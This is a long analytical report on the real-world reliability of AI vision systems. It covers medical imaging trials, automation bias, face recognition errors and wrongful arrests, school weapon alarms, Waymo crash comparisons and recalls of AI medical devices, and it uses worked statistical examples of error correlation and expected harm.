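During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks on live video for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Sánchez describes two randomised trials of programs that point out possible adenomas on the screen. With the programs, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in a trial of 1,058. In the first trial, most of the gain was in adenomas smaller than 10 mm. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

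A program can also put urgent images at the front of the queue. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested this on 93,326 chest X-rays from five groups of English hospitals. On randomly chosen days, the program moved X-rays it flagged as abnormal up the radiologists' list. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without prioritisation, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not differ statistically significantly (44 days with prioritisation and 46 without).

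The program saved about 13 hours in a process that takes a month and a half, so at best patients would have had their diagnosis about half a day sooner. Woznitza said in UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting" but the appointments and meetings that follow. The result is therefore strong evidence that faster reports were of little use to these patients, though it is not a good test of the program's accuracy.

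Faster alerts can help when staff are ready to act on them. Sánchez also describes a trial at four stroke centres, where a program checked CT scans for blocked arteries in the brain and staff used a group messaging system. Among 243 treated patients, doctors began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better. It also introduced the program and the messaging together, so the messaging may account for some of the time saved.

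The PROTEUS trial had a less clear outcome. It randomly assigned 2,341 patients with suspected heart disease at 20 British hospitals to a heart ultrasound with or without AI assistance. The aim was to refer the right patients for a more invasive test. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* reports that referrals had an AUC of 0.63 with the program and 0.55 without it, but the program failed the trial's main test because the estimate was very imprecise. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.22 to 0.39, so the program could have made referrals much better or much worse.

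### How much a second checker adds

A second reader adds less if both tend to miss the same cancers, and a short formula gives the size of the effect. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of cancers that each reader misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

q₁ × q₂ + ρ × √(q₁ × (1 − q₁) × q₂ × (1 − q₂)).

The first term is the share that both would miss if their errors were independent. The second is the extra share they miss because they tend to fail on the same images. If each reader misses 10%, the first term is 1%. With a correlation of 0.4, both miss

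0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%.

Adding an independent second reader would therefore eliminate nine-tenths of the misses, while adding the correlated one would eliminate only a little over half.

The same formula applies to false alarms, but with the opposite effect. If each reader wrongly flags 5% of healthy women and the clinic recalls anyone whom either reader flags, two readers who make different errors will miss fewer cancers than two who make the same errors, but the clinic will recall more healthy women.

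| Correlation between errors | Cancers that both miss | Healthy women whom at least one flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.8% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Two readers therefore need a good way to settle disagreements, such as the meetings in MASAI. Otherwise, extra false alarms cancel out much of the benefit of having a different kind of second reader.

In the chest X-ray trial, doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 of the patients. The radiologist had reported the X-ray as normal in 86 of these cases, the program in 55, and both in 33. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only about 8 cases. The actual number implies a correlation of about 0.41 between their errors.

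This estimate is rough. The program was available to radiologists on all days of the trial, so its output may have influenced their reports. A report also counted as abnormal even if the abnormality had nothing to do with the cancer. And some lung cancers don't show up on an X-ray. Both readers will miss those, as any additional reader would, and this raises the correlation.

In 53 of the 558 cases, only the program reported an abnormality. These patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days when the radiologist also reported an abnormality, so acting on the program's reports might have helped some of them. But it would have meant a lot of extra work, because the program and the radiologist disagreed about at least one finding on 30.3% of all X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing that needed action in 81% of them.

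Laboratory comparisons have found that classifiers share more errors with each other than with people, so a person and a machine should be more accurate together than two equally accurate machines. Liu and colleagues tested this with their classifiers of small photographs. A simple method of combining human and machine answers was more accurate than people alone, a machine alone or two machines together.

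### When the reader sees the machine's answer

A second opinion is worth less if the reader sees the first one and goes along with it. The tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it is called automation bias. It makes the reader's errors more like the machine's, which raises the correlation in the formula.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed an AI program had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly, as reported by Sánchez.

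| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are very large, even among the most experienced radiologists. But the experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so part of each gap could come from correct suggestions helping. The researchers may also have had to choose believable wrong suggestions. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a program's would be in clinical use, and no patient's health was at stake. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but it can't be used to estimate how often this will happen in a hospital.

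A program can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without a program's marks. For cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the marks and 39% with them. If a program misses 10% of cancers, these figures imply that the program and the reader would both miss 2.9% of all cancers when the reader works without the marks, and 6.1% when the reader sees them. The study was small and deliberately included many of the program's errors, but it suggests that readers take the absence of a mark as a sign that an image is normal.

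In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers said it came from an AI system or a human expert. Training may not be enough to prevent the problem. Doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately about written cases when a language model gave them wrong suggestions, although the study had no untrained group for comparison.

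MASAI seems to have avoided serious harm from automation bias, since radiologists found more cancers and interval cancers stayed within the trial's limit. It may have helped that radiologists read the images before turning on the program's marks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance in CT-Based Pulmonary Nodule Detection* examined when to use a program to look for small growths in the lung. Radiologists found more of them with a program's help, whether they used it from the start or only after their own reading. But the studies didn't allow a direct comparison, so it is unclear which is better. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may rely more heavily on a program once they know that trials have found it safe.

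### When people ignore good advice

People can also lose accuracy by trusting a good program too little. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested a program that looks for a blockage in which part of a child's bowel slides into the next part. The program found 81.7% of cases on X-rays. Three radiologists found 49.7% on their own and 47.6% when they could see the program's answers, so they must have rejected a correct alarm in at least 34% of cases. Yet their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93%, so they may have used the program mainly to withdraw their own false alarms.

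Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with professional radiologists. They varied whether the radiologists saw a program's estimated probabilities and whether they saw the patient's history. The history improved the diagnoses, but the program's estimates did not do so consistently. The radiologists gave the estimates too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

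To see why the second mistake matters, suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9, and that a certain shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by 9. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the probability at 50%. If the program raises an alarm because of the same shadow, it adds no information and the probability is still 50%. A radiologist who counts the alarm as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 9 again and arrives at 90%.

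Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a person or the program, and rarely to a person with the program's help. This seems reasonable for their setting. The Swedish MASAI trial shows that a combination can do better than the usual human procedure, but this is compatible with their conclusion, because the trial never tested the program alone and so cannot show whether the combination was the best option.

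*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments on many kinds of task, some unrelated to images. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging which of the AI's answers to accept.

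The prostate scan study fits this pattern, since its readers did better with the machine's help than without it, but worse than the machine alone. That improvement might still be worthwhile for a hospital that currently uses only radiologists.

Some readers gain much more than others. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, 13 readers looked for abnormalities in ultrasound images of fetuses. With a program's help, their average sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5%, and their specificity also rose. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, senior trainees' sensitivity rose from 55.4% to 64.1%. Fully qualified radiologists' sensitivity rose only from 68.5% to 70.5%, which could be due to chance. Less skilled readers have more to gain from good advice, but the mammography experiment with false suggestions indicates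 that they are also the most easily misled.

### Why unusual errors are hard to supervise

Many plans for using AI have the machine decide first and a person supervise it. A machine that makes unusual errors can be harder to supervise, although those errors make it a good complement to a person when the two judge separately.

If a program misses an obvious tumour, a radiologist who reads every image from scratch will probably find it. A supervisor with hundreds of the program's results to check may miss it, because the supervisor is likely to concentrate on images that look difficult, where a human colleague would make mistakes. Reading every image carefully would solve this but remove most of the saving in work.

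The supervisor has little basis for correcting a program that bases its answer on something people can't see. For example, eye doctors checking the program that tells men from women in photographs of the back of the eye would have to accept its answers on trust or overrule some of them more or less at random. If the program is usually right, overruling it at random will mostly turn right answers into wrong ones.

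This argument rests on how people distribute their attention, and trials have not tested it directly. The eye-tracking study supports part of it, since readers using the program overlooked cancers that they would often have found alone. A clinic could reduce the risk by having a person read some of the images without seeing the program's answer. Disagreements on those images would show how often the program misses something, and the clinic would keep most of the reduction in workload.

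### Skill after regular use of AI

Doctors still need to be able to work without the program because it sometimes fails. In MASAI, a software fault prevented Transpara from analysing 342 mammograms, and radiologists read them in the usual way. Doctors may become worse at searching without the program if they get less practice at it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced a program that points out adenomas, but their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the program arrived. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence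 interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

A fall of this size would be worrying if the program caused it, but the study was observational and did not assign patients or doctors at random, so the fall may have other causes. Patients who had an unassisted colonoscopy after the program arrived may have differed from earlier ones, for example if doctors preferred to use the program on higher-risk patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. Seasonal changes or a growing workload could also have contributed. Three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill would last.

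Even if the loss of skill is real, the program could still do more good than harm. In the two randomised trials of colonoscopy, detection rates rose by about 9 and 14 points when doctors used a program. If using it also lowers their rate by 6 points whenever it is switched off, the average detection rate rises as long as doctors use it in more than about 30% to 40% of procedures. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different hospitals. Patients whose doctor works without the program would still be worse off than before. A trial could measure the loss of skill much more reliably by giving the program to randomly chosen doctors for a year and then comparing how all the doctors perform without it.

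## Records of systems in use

Records of ordinary use cover conditions that a study can't fully reproduce, such as badly lit rooms, slow internet connections and hurried staff. They also reflect how rare the target really is, whereas reader studies usually deliberately include extra cases. But people keep these records to run a service, not to measure accuracy, so the records often lack figures needed to work out an error rate. A newspaper can report a wrongful arrest even when nobody has published how many searches the police ran. A hospital that gives a program to all its staff at once has no comparison group. Missed targets are especially hard to count. A clinic learns of a false alarm when further tests find nothing, but it may learn of a missed cancer only years later, or never.

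### Breast screening in Germany

One of the largest favourable records comes from PRAIM, a study within Germany's breast screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women at 12 sites, using machines from five manufacturers. Two radiologists read each examination independently, as is normal in Germany, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with an AI program for that examination.

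The program tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these to be normal, the program displayed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could keep or change the decision. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two radiologists used the viewer.

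Letting radiologists choose which viewer to use created a bias that the researchers had not foreseen. Radiologists could see the normal tag before they opened the images. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because its zoom functions were better. The AI group therefore had a larger share of easy examinations, with 59.4% tagged normal compared with 53.3% in the other group.

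Eisemann and colleagues replaced their planned analysis with one that weights each examination. They estimated the probability e that an examination would be AI-supported, given who its radiologists were and whether it had the normal tag. They gave AI-supported examinations a weight of 1 − e and all others a weight of e.

Suppose a pair of radiologists uses AI for 900 of 1,000 tagged examinations and 300 of 1,000 untagged ones. The tagged examinations contribute 900 × 0.1 = 90 to the AI group and 100 × 0.9 = 90 to the other group. The untagged ones contribute 300 × 0.7 = 210 to the AI group and 700 × 0.3 = 210 to the other. After weighting, both groups have the same mix of easy and difficult examinations.

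| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment raises the gain in cancers found from about 8% to 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). It also changes the recall rate with AI from 16% higher to 2.5% lower, though the latter difference could be due to chance. Results that depend this much on a statistical model call for some caution. The researchers checked their method by applying it to a comparison in which AI should have made no difference, and found a difference of only 0.8%. This is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain. Some of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the program.

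The safety net's alerts provide more direct evidence. Radiologists changed their decision after an alert 1,077 times, and doctors diagnosed 204 cancers in these women. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues state that these cancers would have been missed without the alerts, although the second radiologist might have flagged some of them.

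The benefit to the women is less clear. More than half of the adjusted gain was in situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be chance. In the Swedish MASAI trial, by contrast, most of the extra cancers were invasive. More of PRAIM's gain could therefore be overdiagnosis. Its first results also did not include interval cancers, which take two to three years of follow-up to count.

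The normal tag may also have made radiologists less careful. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the other group, they found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the program had rated normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but the cancer counts are small and the radiologists' choices could have affected them. The 20 cancers may understate how many a careful reader would have found, which matters for proposals to leave tagged examinations unread.

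As in PRAIM, a Danish breast screening programme found more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings after the programme introduced AI, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. A comparison of earlier and later periods can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes, such as new staff or equipment. But the randomised MASAI trial also found more cancers with AI, so AI probably caused at least some of the gain in Germany and Denmark.

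### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so clinics photograph the back of patients' eyes to find the damage early. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested a Google program on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The program found 97% of the cases that needed a specialist, compared with 74% for human graders, and correctly identified 96% of those that did not, compared with 98% for the graders. However, all of these images were clear enough to grade.

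*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) draws on observations of and interviews with nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a program to screen for diabetic eye disease. In the first six months, the program rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room that could be darkened, and photographs taken in a bright room are often too dim because light shrinks the pupil. Slow internet connections delayed results and lengthened queues. The rules required nurses to refer patients with rejected images to a specialist, which could mean a long journey for someone with healthy eyes.

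Rejected photographs can account for most of a clinic's referrals, even if the program is as accurate on clear images as it was in the stored-image test. Suppose that 1,000 patients have one photograph each, 8% of the patients need a specialist, and the program rejects 210 of the photographs. With the sensitivity and specificity from the test, it would flag about 90 of the other 790 patients, 61 of them correctly. The clinic would therefore refer about 300 patients, 210 of them only because of a poor photograph.

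Later results were better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients screened in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. The program was 94.7% accurate at recognising disease that threatened patients' sight. It found 91.4% of these cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work, with about the same specificity. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight. The program can evidently work well in ordinary clinics, but a specialist checked every image as a precaution, so the study can't show what would happen without that check.

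### How accurate face recognition is

A face recognition program gives two photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests such programs. Its tests use stored photographs, but these come from working government databases and the collections are very large.

The best face recognition programs now make very few errors on good photographs. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that in 2025 a program by the Japanese company NEC had an error rate of 0.07% when searching 12 million police portraits. Results vary between products. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a program that ranked 112th out of more than 350 failed to match 1.08% of pairs of border photographs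 of the same person when its threshold allowed one false match per million comparisons of different people.

Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's tests, lists very poor images, long gaps between photographs, children and facial injuries as the main remaining causes of error (Grother 2026, in *Face Recognition*). When one program from 2024 searched for people whose stored photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Programs can also give two different people a high similarity score when one image is tiny, such as 32 × 24 pixels. A blurred figure in a security video may therefore produce a false match as well as a miss. NIST's low error rates don't apply to such images. For its 2019 study of demographic differences, NIST used 18.27 million official photographs and none from video surveillance.

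Poor photography can also cause differences between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that too little light raises the miss rate for dark-skinned people, and too much light raises it for fair-skinned people. But the false match rate varies between groups even with excellent photographs. One possible reason is that developers trained the program on too few faces from some groups, so it is worse at telling those faces apart.

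In 2019, NIST found that the false match rates of face recognition programs often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Some products still have large gaps. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, from December 2025, gives examples from database searches. One program's false alarm rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for European women, and another's was 19 times as high for West African women as for European women. A better program's rate for any group was at most three times its rate for European women.

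These ratios depend partly on who is in the database. NIST's contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women, and a search is more likely to produce a false match when the database contains a larger number of similar faces. If false matches occurred only within each of these groups, allowing for their sizes would reduce the factor of 200 to about 60 and raise the factor of 19 to about 50, making the two gaps similar. A buyer can avoid much of the problem by choosing a better program, but the false alarm rates on NIST's database won't directly predict those on the buyer's own.

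The size of the database also affects false alarms in general. If f is the chance of a false match in one comparison, NIST gives the chance of at least one false match in a search of N people as

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ,

which is close to N × f when that product is small. This assumes that the program compares the photograph with each person separately, as most do. With f at one in a million, a search of 1,000 people gives a false match about 0.1% of the time. A search of 12 million people almost always gives at least one, and about 12 on average. To keep the false alarm rate at 1% in a database of that size, f would have to be about one in 1.2 billion.

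### Wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors, as of March 2026. Some cases have probably never become public. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches.

In a police investigation, the program often has no threshold. It returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar people in the database, however low their scores are. Grother points out that if the culprit isn't in the database, this gives a false alarm rate of 100%, because every candidate is wrong. The search is supposed to work this way. It produces leads, and people have to reject the wrong ones.

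People often make mistakes when they check the possible matches that face recognition software returns. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error rates in users of automatic face recognition software*, gave people lists of eight candidates to compare with a photograph. Students made errors on more than half of the lists with adult faces, and passport officers who used such software at work did no better. Specialist examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

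Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit in 2020 involved errors by both a face recognition program and people. Given a poor image from a shop's security video, the program suggested Williams, who was not the thief. Detectives put his photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and she picked him. Her choice added little independent evidence, because the program had already selected Williams for resembling the man in the same video.

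Sometimes the police already have evidence that should rule out a face recognition match. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her for a carjacking, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that video showed a suspect who was not pregnant. A more accurate program would produce fewer wrong leads, but checking evidence such as an alibi would prevent arrests even when a lead is wrong. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result or on a line-up based only on such a result.

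False matches can also harm people without any police investigation. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the Federal Trade Commission found that the system generated thousands of false matches. Staff confronted customers, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. False alarms were more common at shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. The commission banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

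### Weapon alarms at schools

In October 2025, police pointed guns at Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and handcuffed him. The Baltimore Banner reports that they found only a Doritos bag. A program made by Omnilert had classified the bag as a gun. According to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School AI Security*, the company blamed the lighting, the bag's colours and the way he held it.

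A communication failure followed the program's mistake. The district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal didn't know about the cancellation, and the police became involved. Officials said at first that the technology had worked as intended, and the district later announced retraining for staff.

Most alerts from such a system will be false because guns in schools are so rare. The district's program watches more than 7,000 cameras. Suppose that in a year it checks a million objects in people's hands, and two of them are guns. Suppose also that it detects 95% of guns and raises a false alarm for only 1 in 10,000 other objects. Using the formula for positive predictive value from the start of this report, or simply counting the alarms, gives

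- true alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- false alarms: 999,998 × 0.0001 ≈ 100
- share of alarms that are true: 1.9 / 101.9 ≈ 1.9%

About 98% of the alarms would be false even though the program classified 99.99% of the objects correctly. For half of the alarms to be true, it would have to raise false alarms for only about 2 objects in a million. These numbers are invented, but most alarms will be false whenever a system's false alarm rate is much higher than the frequency of guns. A school should therefore expect most alerts to be false and decide in advance who will check them before armed police arrive.

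Some people, including Allen's family, said the alert was racially biased. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that it was not. One alert is very weak evidence either way. Investigators would need the program's false alarm rate for each group over many alerts to find out whether it treats groups differently.

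The program can also miss real guns. In January 2025, an Omnilert system failed to detect the gun used in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. Officials said this was because of the gunman's position relative to the cameras. A test on clear pictures of guns would not reveal this kind of failure. A school where nobody has brought a gun also can't use its own records to estimate how often the system would miss one.

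### Driverless cars

A driverless car uses machine vision to find other vehicles, pedestrians and signals, but its crash record also depends on its other systems and its surroundings. Waymo's cars also have radar, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and software that predicts what other road users will do and plans the route. A low crash rate is therefore only indirect evidence that a car's vision is reliable.

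Waymo has published much more detailed comparisons with human drivers than most companies have. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities. They took the human rates from police crash records and estimates of miles driven, and left out motorways. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure is less certain, with a confidence interval of 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare.

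Waymo must report even minor crashes, while human drivers often don't tell the police about theirs. The researchers assumed that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so they multiplied the human rate by 1 / (1 − 0.32), or about 1.47. This estimate is open to question, but the correction changes the result little. Without it, the reduction in pedestrian injury crashes would still be about 88%.

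A more serious concern is that the researchers worked for Waymo. The company publishes the underlying data, so others can check many of the calculations. Insurance records give similar results, although Waymo staff took part in that study too. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) used claims data from the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two injury claims, where average human drivers would have had about 26. It still had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent cars with modern safety features would have had, so the age of other people's cars doesn't explain the gap.

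Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that Waymo has driven too few miles to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so on average they would have fewer than one in the 56.7 million miles Waymo's cars drove. He also argues that a good average doesn't excuse dangerous behaviour in particular situations. Both points seem right, and they are compatible with strong evidence that the cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate.

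American drivers must usually stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Waymo after a video showed one of its driverless cars going around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, including some after the company had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

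None of these passes in Austin injured a child, so they don't appear in injury crash rates. They are known mainly because the buses carry cameras. Human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally, and a fair comparison would need to account for how many stopped buses each group encountered. But repeated violations after an update are good evidence of a systematic fault, whatever the human rate is.

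Other official actions concerned collisions. In May 2025, Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles because those running older software could hit chains, gates and similar barriers that are obvious to most drivers. It had already updated the software. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation. Waymo said that the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The estimate for the human driver may be right, but it comes from Waymo's own simulation.

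### Recalls of medical devices

A recalled product may stay in use. A software recall can mean just an update, as with Waymo's cars. Makers in the United States may also correct recalled medical devices in hospitals without removing them.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. Most of these devices are for medical imaging, but some are of other kinds, such as heart monitors. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) were recalled, 182 times in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. The recalls were concentrated among devices that had entered the market with little or no clinical evaluation, which suggests that better testing might have found some of the faults earlier.

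About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This is partly because the devices are new, since one authorised in late 2023 could have had only an early recall by the end of 2024. Still, many faults came to light soon after hospitals could start using the devices, so the first year is a good time to monitor them closely.

The 6.3% is not an error rate, because it doesn't account for how often doctors used each device or how many patients a fault affected. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a problem, so a reliable program whose maker checks it carefully may be recalled more often than one that misses a few more cancers without anyone noticing.

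## Turning the evidence into a judgement of reliability

A vision system may have a good record on real patients and also make errors that no person would make. Whether those errors should count against the system depends partly on what reliability means.

### Two arguments about strange errors

One argument is that a strange error is evidence about how a system works. If a classifier calls a building an ostrich because of a pattern nobody can see, it can't be relying only on the features that make something an ostrich. Some of its test score probably came from cues that happened to go with the right answers in the test images. Those cues may be missing or misleading at another hospital or on another road, so the system may be less accurate there.

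The opposing view is that reliability should be judged by how often a system causes harm under stated conditions. A missed tumour does the same damage whether or not a radiologist would also have missed it. People make strange errors too, and nobody concludes from the gorilla experiment that radiologists can't find lung nodules. On this view, if somebody has measured how often a system causes harm where it will be used, knowing that its errors are odd adds nothing to the judgement of its reliability.

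The argument from harm rates is right that a user ultimately needs to know how often a system causes harm. But a rate measured in one place can be badly wrong in another, which is a valid concern in the argument from strange errors. For example, the pneumonia network that used the hospital as a cue did much worse on X-rays from elsewhere.

Strangeness is an imperfect sign of that problem, though. A pneumothorax classifier that relies on chest drains misses untreated patients, and those misses look like ordinary human errors. The network that tells men from women in photographs of the eye is very accurate, even though it uses cues that doctors can't see.

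The arguments differ most clearly over systems with the same test score. If strange errors are a sign that a system relies on bad cues, the systems with the strangest errors should lose the most accuracy in new conditions, whereas if strangeness is irrelevant, it shouldn't help predict the loss. Researchers could check this by taking many classifiers that are equally accurate at one hospital, measuring how much each one's errors overlap with radiologists' errors, and comparing how much accuracy each one loses at other hospitals.

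The evidence is mixed. Models adjusted to match human judgements of similarity also did better on images unlike their training data, which favours the argument from strange errors. But Noisy Student was more accurate than people on distorted pictures, although its errors were not especially human-like. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test images predicts their accuracy on shifted ones. That only partly favours the argument from harm rates, because a score can predict which of two classifiers will do better without predicting how often either will fail. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, for example, classifiers ranked in almost the same order as on the original but were clearly less accurate.

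### Expected harm

A user who accepts that harm is what matters can estimate it by listing the conditions in which the system will work. The expected harm per case is

H = Σ f × e × k,

where f is the share of cases that fall under a condition, e is the system's error rate in that condition, k is the average cost of an error there, and Σ means adding up over all the conditions.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs that detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays. The hospital counts a false alarm as one unit of harm. Missing a patient who already has a drain counts as about one unit too, since doctors are already treating the condition, but missing an untreated patient counts as 100 units.

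| Condition | Share of X-rays | Cost of an error | Program A's error rate | Program B's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 90% | 1 | 2% | 5% |
| Pneumothorax with a drain | 8% | 1 | 5% | 10% |
| Untreated pneumothorax | 2% | 100 | 40% | 10% |

In 1,000 X-rays, program A makes 18 + 4 + 8 = 30 errors and program B makes 45 + 8 + 2 = 55, so A is more accurate (97.0% against 94.5%). But A's expected harm is 18 + 4 + 800 = 822 units, more than three times B's, which is 45 + 8 + 200 = 253.

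The figure of 100 is a guess, but program B does less harm whenever missing an untreated patient is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. But in a group of patients without drains, program A would do less harm if fewer than about 1 in 1,000 had a pneumothorax, because its lower rate of false alarms would then outweigh its misses.

Strange errors can affect this calculation by giving a reason to doubt the error rate for a condition that nobody has tested. They can also increase the expected harm from an error if a person checks the results. Suppose a checker catches 90% of ordinary errors but only 50% of strange ones. A strange error is then five times as likely to reach a patient, so its expected harm is five times as high if missed errors of both kinds are equally harmful. This is consistent with the argument from harm rates, because strangeness matters here through its effect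 on harm.

### What a test without failures can show

Some errors are so harmful that a user wants evidence that they almost never happen. Suppose a system makes no such error in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After 3,000 images without an error, the 95% upper bound on a system's error rate is 3 / 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A system with a higher error rate would have had more than a 95% chance of making at least one error in the test. A hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year could still see about 100 errors a year from a system with an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

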